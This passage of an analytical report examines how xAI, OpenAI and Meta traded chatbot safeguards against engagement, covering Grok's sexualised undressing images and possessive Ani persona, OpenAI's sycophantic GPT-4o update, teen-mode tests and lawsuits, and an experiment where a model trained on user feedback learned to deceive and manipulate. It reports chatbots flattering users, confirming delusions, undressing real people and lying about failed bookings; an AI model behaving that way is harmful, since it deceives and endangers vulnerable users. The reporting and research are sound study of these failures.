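xAI's companion characters leaned towards the second method. Within weeks of Musk's return to the company's offices, xAI released Ani, a sexualised character drawn in the style of Japanese animation. The *Post* obtained and verified source code from Grok's website that contained Ani's instructions. They told the chatbot to be extremely jealous, to be possessive of the user and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion's instructions were to ask a fun question or tell a story if the conversation stalled.

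De Freitas and colleagues' audit couldn't show why companion apps produced clingy goodbyes. The cause of Ani's possessiveness is much less doubtful, because xAI wrote it into the character's instructions. Those instructions are the clearest evidence that staff at either company designed a chatbot to hold people's attention.

### Image editing and the wave of sexualised pictures

xAI added sexual settings to its image tools over the same months. The main dates come from City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), a consumer-protection lawsuit, and from the *Post*.

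| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | xAI launches Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode for explicit content |
| About 7 August | xAI makes it free for all users |
| About 17 November | Grok 4.1 expands image generation and editing |
| December | X, the social network that xAI had bought in March, gives every account holder the editing tools |
| Early January 2026 | xAI limits image generation on X to paying users |
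| Later in January | X says it will block pictures of real people in revealing clothing where they are illegal |

With the December release, anyone on X could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask it to put the person in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Some later accounts, including *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), treat all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but sexualised images that appear to depict children are not necessarily all illegal.

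X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two of the *Post*'s sources. X's filters mostly matched pictures against a database of known abuse images, so they could not detect new pictures made by Grok. A worker on the image generator estimated that, since the spring, Grok had complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone.

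xAI had few people who could fix this. The *Post* reports that xAI's AI safety team, which dealt with major harms, had two or three members for most of 2025. Herald Business, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that the team had about six members by the end of the year and has since shrunk. Safety staff at X also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. In early December, as the editing tools were reaching everyone, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

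Musk joined in the trend on 31 December by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini with the comment "Perfect". xAI said nothing publicly for days. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explains that Grok posted an apology because a user asked it to write one. Some readers took the apology for an admission by the company, but it is not evidence of what xAI knew or intended.

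### xAI's restrictions and reasons

The first restriction limited image generation on X to subscribers, which reduced free use but not the harm a subscriber could do. Virginia's attorney general later said in a lawsuit that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable". A paywall has some value as a safeguard because a payment card makes an abuser easier to trace. But refusing to sexualise any uploaded photograph would have been more effective, without requiring Grok to identify the person pictured or check for consent.

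X promised to block such pictures only where they were illegal. The *Post* found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app.

Musk said that Grok follows each country's laws and won't produce anything illegal, apart from occasional "adversarial hacking" that xAI fixes immediately. He compared permitted nudity of imaginary adults to an R-rated film. That position is coherent, and many people would agree with it, but it doesn't cover the pictures of real women, which users got by asking for them in plain words. Musk also said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin. His denial doesn't address the images of children in underwear or bikinis, which were the subject of much of the complaint.

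xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence after being taken over by SpaceX, blames users. It says that explicit images of real people without their consent have no place in Grok, and that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that the company first sued a user in July 2026, accusing a South Carolina man of using Grok to make sexual abuse images of children. By late November it had brought at least three such cases.

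### What courts and regulators have done

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. The same month, 35 American attorneys general wrote to xAI, arguing that the company had designed the explicit modes as "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They also wanted every X user to be able to stop Grok from editing their pictures, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office.

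A Dutch court has gone furthest, in a case where Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online abuse, sought an emergency order against X and xAI. The companies argued that they could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. They pointed to their January safeguards, but a demonstration on 9 March showed that Grok could still digitally undress people without their consent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* reports that the companies did not dispute that Grok had made a video of an identifiable person without checking for consent.

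On 26 March the Amsterdam court prohibited the use of Grok to undress Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok while people could use it to make illegal content. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, so a company that ignored the order would reach the limit in 100 days. Offlimits (2026) reads the order as worldwide in effect because Grok did not, at the time, check where the people in its pictures lived. xAI could avoid that worldwide effect by adding such a check.

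Most other cases are unfinished. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January and narrowed it to illegal content in October (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It has made no findings on Grok, though X fixed a separate fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. Jess Asato, a British MP, has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). In the EU, a ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December.

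The European Commission opened an investigation of X in January and had not decided it by 3 December. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, finds that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without assessing Grok in any of them. This omission left X little basis for planning Grok's safeguards. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The complaint quotes Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent" and put few limits on sexual content. Both lawsuits rely heavily on earlier journalism,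 so they don't independently confirm the *Post*'s account where they repeat it.

When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it told investors that Grok had modes "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved" output, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. This shows that the permissiveness was deliberate, though it isn't an admission of wrongdoing, since companies must list their risks in such a filing. SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could come from complaints about Grok's images, as Wired reported in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The most SpaceX could lose under the Dutch order is about 2% of that amount.

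### Usage, haste and ideology

Meta documented what it allowed more clearly than xAI did. Its standards list the departments that approved them and state the limits, so outsiders can see what Meta permitted and hold it accountable for any changes. Much of the evidence about what Musk wanted at xAI comes from people's accounts of meetings. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, says she saw him message engineers asking them to make Grok "more 'based'", slang for bold and unapologetic. She is in a custody dispute with him and was a target of Grok's images. But xAI also had written instructions, and those for its Ani character controlled a chatbot more directly than Meta's guide for contractors did.

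Meta's haste to release its chatbots explains their weak safeguards at least as much as its pursuit of engagement does. Alex Hanna, a researcher quoted by Hendrix, thinks Meta rushed the chatbots out to take market share from OpenAI. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, blames a preference for engagement over safety. Zuckerberg reportedly objected to slow releases and to boring chatbots, which supports both explanations. Employees who worked on the products also told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. But no published forecast or test shows how much stricter rules for children would have reduced usage or revenue. Meta deleted the romantic passages from its rules soon after a reporter asked about them, which suggests that nobody there considered them essential to either.

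xAI was catching up too, since Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store. Unlike Meta, it advertised having fewer restrictions as a reason to choose its product. Opposition to censorship therefore served as a principle and a sales pitch at once, and Musk had voiced it well before he introduced the new metric. It can explain rude jokes and fictional nudity. It can't explain instructions for a jealous companion, which have nothing to do with free expression and a great deal to do with keeping people in the conversation.

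Sexual content may also have become too large a part of Grok's usage for xAI to give up easily. Herald Business reports that two former employees told The Information it accounted for more than half of Grok's traffic. If they are right, banning it entirely would have threatened most of the product's use. Meta, by contrast, could suspend its AI characters for teenagers without affecting the feeds that earn its advertising revenue.

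xAI would probably have lost much less traffic by protecting real people. SpaceX reported in a filing that its models generated 10 billion images a month in early 2026, or about 330 million a day. Three million sexualised images over 11 days is about 270,000 a day, less than 0.1% of that total. The two figures may not count the same things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that xAI could have blocked the sexualised images with little loss of use. The tiny safety team and the unheeded warnings suggest haste and neglect as much as a decision to protect traffic.

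The scandal brought xAI attention. Worldwide daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December, and Musk boasted about its app store ranking. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a report in *Le Monde* that Vergnolle cites. The downloads don't prove this, because a company can profit from a scandal it didn't plan, and some people may have come for Grok's new model. Musk's posts during the wave show that he saw the attention as good for Grok. Proving the prosecutors' theory would require evidence that he expected the benefit beforehand or delayed the restrictions to prolong it.

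## ChatGPT: user approval, retention and advertising

xAI instructed its character Ani to be possessive. OpenAI gave ChatGPT no instruction to flatter people, but in 2025 it trained the chatbot on their approval, and flattery was the result. The company withdrew that update within days and published two accounts of the mistake. It has since made other decisions about ChatGPT's safeguards while under pressure to gain users and revenue, and the public record of those is thinner.

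### How user ratings produced flattery

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports this exchange. The *New York Times* investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

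This behaviour is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in poor mental health.

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals assess whether a reply is correct, is safe, or follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. OpenAI gives each signal a weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

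Adding a signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest reply about the cereal cafe scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 8. The honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.4 if ratings count for 20% of the total, but the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6.5 if they count for 50%. The switch happens at 40%, even though the scores on the main signal stay the same.

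OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. The update also included fresher data and better use of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but such tests can't detect a problem that appears only in combination.

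Ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people rate a reply before they have acted on it. The cafe's owner might give business advice a thumbs-up in April, follow it, and go bankrupt in December. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with bad business advice, but it would help less with a user who stays delighted for months with a chatbot that confirms a delusion.

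Some OpenAI staff had warned earlier that training too heavily on users' preferences could make the model unsafe, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. According to the report, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on comparisons in which users chose the reply they preferred. ChatGPT showed millions of these a day. Early versions trained heavily this way did no better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them, so engineers kept using the method for later updates despite the warnings.

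### Why OpenAI released the update anyway

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of the model's personality and of abilities such as mathematics and coding. It also runs safety tests that can block a launch. In April 2025 the safety tests mostly covered deliberate misuse, although OpenAI also checked the model's answers on suicide and health. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users or agreeing with them all the time. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

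The A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users, also looked good. OpenAI judged the model by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because the company had also trained the model on thumbs ratings, the test partly measured how well the model had learned to win approval. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

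The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the concern stayed in that channel and never became a formal test result. Either way, staff who had doubts could only offer their impressions against the metrics that supported release.

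OpenAI launched the model because of positive signals from users, and now calls that decision "the wrong call". The facts are fairly certain because the company has been candid about them. The flattery was a training error, since nobody appears to have wanted it. The release was a mild case of erosion, since the company overruled a working safeguard, the hands-on check, because of user approval and usage. But there is no sign that the decision-makers knew how the model would treat someone in a crisis. Meta, by contrast, rejected a private default after its growth team had forecast how many teenagers the change would lose.

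OpenAI moved quickly to reduce the flattery. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its release process.

- It added tests for sycophancy to the checks before a launch.
- It said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B test looks good.
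- In some cases, volunteers would try a model and give direct feedback before the general release.
- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

The power to block releases over personality matters most, because a gain in retention can no longer simply override a tester's judgment. Outsiders can't check how often OpenAI uses this power, but the company does sometimes hold a model back at a commercial cost. In September 2026 it chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

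The rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an earlier version would have been less flattering but also worse at mathematics, science and coding. GG therefore remained the default until August. OpenAI knew about the fault and still delayed adopting a safer model. However, the reported reason for keeping GG was its abilities, and the *Times* cites nobody who argued for it because people used it more.

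### Return visits and time spent

OpenAI began as a research organisation and did not always count visits. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the *Times* that OpenAI's decision to hire an audience-measurement company in early 2023 was controversial because some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

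OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT was useful. Five months later, when announcing its advertising plans, the company said more bluntly, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

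Nothing in the public record contradicts that sentence, but HH's results limit how reassuring it is. HH did well on daily return, not on time spent, and people may come back to a chatbot because it helps them or because it flatters them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made a similar point in an interview with Hill for an earlier *Times* article, which Longreads (2025) excerpts. He said that a human slowly going insane looks to a corporation "like an additional monthly user". This describes the metric accurately, but it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted such users.

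The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says OpenAI optimised the chatbot "specifically to boost interaction rates". This goes further than the *Times* investigation it summarises, in which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that return rates influenced which version the company chose and describe the destabilising effect on some users as inadvertent.

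### Users in crisis

The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. These cases show that the chatbot sometimes fed delusions, but not how often or how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway, because reporters found the cases one by one among hundreds of millions of users.

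In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for conversations that showed signs of distress. In October, the company published *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*, which estimates the share of users who showed signs of crisis in a given week. The last column below applies those rates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

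| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The Decoder added these rows to get its figure of about three million people a week, so it counted anyone with two of the signs twice. The rates also don't measure harm that ChatGPT caused, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some will mention it to a chatbot. Estimating ChatGPT's effect would require comparing users who had different versions of the model.

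OpenAI has enough users to run that comparison. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, it would need about 2.3 million people per group to detect a 10% rise in a sign that 0.07% of users show. That is less than half a percent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. The company would also need an accurate way to detect the sign, which it didn't check for in its small test of HH.

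Heavy ChatGPT use may be a warning sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users in autumn 2024 and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The most active users, who look like successes in usage data, therefore include a disproportionate number who are doing badly. This doesn't prove that heavy use causes harm, because unhappy people may chat more.

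In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusions. OpenAI released a further update in October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% for prompts about suicide.

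The jump from 27% probably overstates the improvement in ordinary use. According to an addendum to GPT-5's safety documentation, OpenAI built its new mental-health tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Those models would therefore score low, leaving their successor plenty of room to improve. The Star (2025) reports that clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller change, with undesired responses falling by 39–52%. The new model still gave roughly half as many bad replies as GPT-4o in these difficult conversations.

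In outside tests, psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group, also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but found that it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI had already admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

### The demand for the old model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users disliked the safer new model. They told OpenAI that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Replika's users had made similar complaints about their companions in 2023. Within days of the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

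Here the pressure came from customers. OpenAI already had a safer product, but some of the people it was meant to protect asked for the previous one, GPT-4o. Most presumably wanted GPT-4o's warm tone and not its tendency to confirm delusions. OpenAI could have taken the time to train a model that kept the warmth without the excessive agreement, or offered GPT-4o for a limited period with closer monitoring. Instead, it sold access to GPT-4o and earned money from the users most attached to the riskier model.

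OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o. Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that in November 2025 OpenAI told developers their access to the model's chat version would end on 16 February 2026. In late January it announced that it would also remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Free users couldn't choose it, so that share understates how many people would have liked it back. OpenAI went ahead despite protests, which shows that it did not put user attachment above everything else.

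In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions. Customers could choose a friendlier or quirkier personality. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

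Of the episodes at OpenAI, this one looks most like deliberate erosion of safeguards. A manager described the safer product as a commercial problem, the company had a numerical usage target, and it was loosening restrictions at about the same time. But the *Times* doesn't report whether or by how much usage fell with the safer model, so "wasn't connecting" might mean a fall, slower growth or poor survey results. Nor does it quote any message proposing friendlier personalities or weaker rules as a way to reach the 5% goal. OpenAI also improved ChatGPT's handling of crises in October, so it may have loosened the chatbot's tone while tightening its most important protections.

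The pressure increased in December, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT faster. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he told staff to delay other projects, including advertising. He also called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between two models' replies. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, takes this to mean that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. That fear is reasonable, since HH came from relying too heavily on the same kind of signal. But "better use" could also mean using it with the safeguards that HH lacked. The outcome depends on whether OpenAI will still hold back a popular model that fails its new sycophancy tests.

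OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and several monthly sales targets in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It has since passed one billion weekly users.

### The plan for adult content

One of the restrictions Altman said he would relax was on sexual content. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI planned to allow "erotica for verified adults". The company had earlier been more cautious. In 2020 Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and some employees worried about users who depended on their companions, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Replika and OpenAI parted ways,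 and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the *Times* that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

OpenAI announced the new plan before settling how erotica might affect users' well-being, a question it said it would put to a newly formed council of outside experts. It has since postponed the launch several times. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported in September that the project had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied. OpenAI had made the plan conditional on reliable ways to check users' ages and keep minors out.

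Sexual content for adults is not harmful in itself. Dropping a ban on it would count as eroding a safeguard only if the ban protected someone and OpenAI dropped it to increase usage. The ban clearly protects children, and it plausibly protects people prone to dependence. So far, OpenAI has forgone whatever usage it would gain by allowing such content.

### Advertising

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for adults on the free tier and on Go, a lower-cost subscription. It had published its advertising principles a month earlier in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Under these principles, ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, advertisers never see conversations, and users can turn off personalisation. More expensive subscriptions have no ads. Free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day, according to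 OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

Two of OpenAI's limits on ads in ChatGPT are safeguards that cost it revenue. OpenAI said it would not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and would not place ads near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics. It introduced both limits with "During our test", which leaves room to change them.

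EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes ChatGPT's reply while another turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find matching ads. A specially trained language model also reads the chat and selects candidate ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that the ads then compete in an auction. Keeping the two systems apart makes it harder for an advertiser to influence an answer, but it doesn't reduce the incentive that advertising gives OpenAI to prolong conversations.

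The ban on ads near mental health topics helps because, if it works, OpenAI pays for the computing in a long conversation about despair and earns no advertising revenue from it. But the system has to detect the subject. The Toronto recruiter's delusion was about mathematics, so a filter might well not have flagged the conversation as sensitive.

At present the incentive from ads is weak. A billion dollars a year from more than a billion weekly users is about $1 each, though more for each person who sees ads, while a Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year. But Meta earns about $71 a year per daily user, nearly all from advertising, so OpenAI's ad revenue has a lot of room to grow. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands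 to 26 new countries* puts the number of countries with ads at 89.

OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. Both are worth monitoring, but neither would show whether ChatGPT was gradually steering people into longer or more commercial conversations. To check, OpenAI could compare conversations on the free tier with those of similar users who see no ads, and publish the result.

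Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that its chatbot Claude would remain free of ads. It argued that even clearly separated ads would create an incentive to maximise how long people use a chatbot and how often they return. It advertised the decision during the Super Bowl. Altman called the company "dishonest" and said it served an expensive product to "rich people", according to AIChief. He argued that free access gives people agency, and said that ChatGPT has more free users in Texas than Claude has total users in the whole United States.

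Altman has a point about access, because someone has to pay for free users' computing. Anthropic also gave up less by forgoing ads than OpenAI would have, since it had fewer free users to show them to and relied more on business customers. Its commitment removes one reason to prolong conversations, but Anthropic, like any subscription business, still has a reason to keep people coming back. It can also reverse the commitment, and said it would explain why if it did.

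### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself on 11 April. According to the *Times*, the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and in its last messages gave him practical help with a method. OpenAI released HH two weeks after his death, so that update cannot have contributed.

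His parents sued in August. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm in the year before he died. Earlier rules required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI instructed the model in May 2024 not to change the subject or end the conversation, and in February 2025 removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and instructed the model to take care instead. The parents say OpenAI made these changes to increase engagement.

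OpenAI's published rules changed over this period, as a comparison of the versions shows, but the commercial motive is only an allegation. There is a legitimate reason to drop flat refusals: a person who confides suicidal thoughts and gets "I can't help with that" may feel rejected and not try anyone else. A good crisis counsellor also stays in the conversation, but refuses to discuss methods and brings in other people, and ChatGPT did not reliably do either in Raine's case. To show that commercial pressure weakened the safeguard, the family would need a record of OpenAI weighing refusals against lost usage. OpenAI denies responsibility, and has said that ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its protections.

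By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits. In June, Florida became the first state to sue it, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September. On 14 October, eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their central claim, that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence.

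OpenAI's own account of HH supports part of this, since the company says it trained on user approval and that the result reinforced negative emotions. But OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, which contradicts the idea that it intended the update to go that far. The states also allege that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing while putting profit first. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, they may be able to win on deception without proving why OpenAI made any particular design choice.

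The suits also accuse OpenAI of releasing AI agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho's refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Arizona's alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents or friends. The incidents may all date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced stronger protections for teenagers. The company replied that it has age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

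### ChatGPT for Teens

The protections are part of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for users it knows or believes to be 13 to 17. The chatbot is not allowed to use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off. Parents who link their account can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

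These are on by default, unlike the optional tools that fewer than 1% of Instagram's users switched on. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, sees them as an admission that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to for adults. That goes too far, because adults can reasonably want a novel with graphic violence or a chatbot that role-plays, though it is harder to see why they would need ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence.

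Common Sense Media's research arm tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play but failed in many other areas.

- Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them.
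- After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.
- It still talked like a friend when a teenager treated it as a person.
- Accounts registered as adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even after the tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes one test in which a tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes writing about harming herself without triggering an alert. Later attempts lasted up to an hour and also triggered no alert.

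The institute takes money from philanthropists and from industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates, but says it controls its own findings. Its before-and-after design is good, and the missed alerts are hard to dismiss. OpenAI may have set a high threshold so that parents don't get false alarms about, for example, a school essay on suicide. That would justify waiting for a second worrying message before alerting parents, but not waiting through an hour of them. The test used adults acting as teenagers, so the failure rates may differ in real conversations.

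The failure to recognise children who register as adults also affects advertising. OpenAI uses the same kind of age prediction to decide who sees ads, so a 13-year-old with a false date of birth may get both the adult chatbot and ads. A stricter check would catch more of these children, but it would also require some adults to prove their age, and some of them would leave. The institute's results don't show whether OpenAI weighed that loss or simply has a poor classifier. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many minors its system misses and how many adults it wrongly restricts.

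## Experiments on models trained or tested for user approval

OpenAI's April 2025 update changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of training on user ratings, and Chai did not report any measure of harm from its live tests. In an experiment, researchers can train a model on approval alone and then look for harm, or randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot and measure the effects.

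### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model this way the year before OpenAI's mishap, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped improving.

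| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
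| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the original experiment, all the simulated users rewarded it, which is unrealistic for people discussing an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with a mixed population. Only users whose backgrounds made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sound advice.

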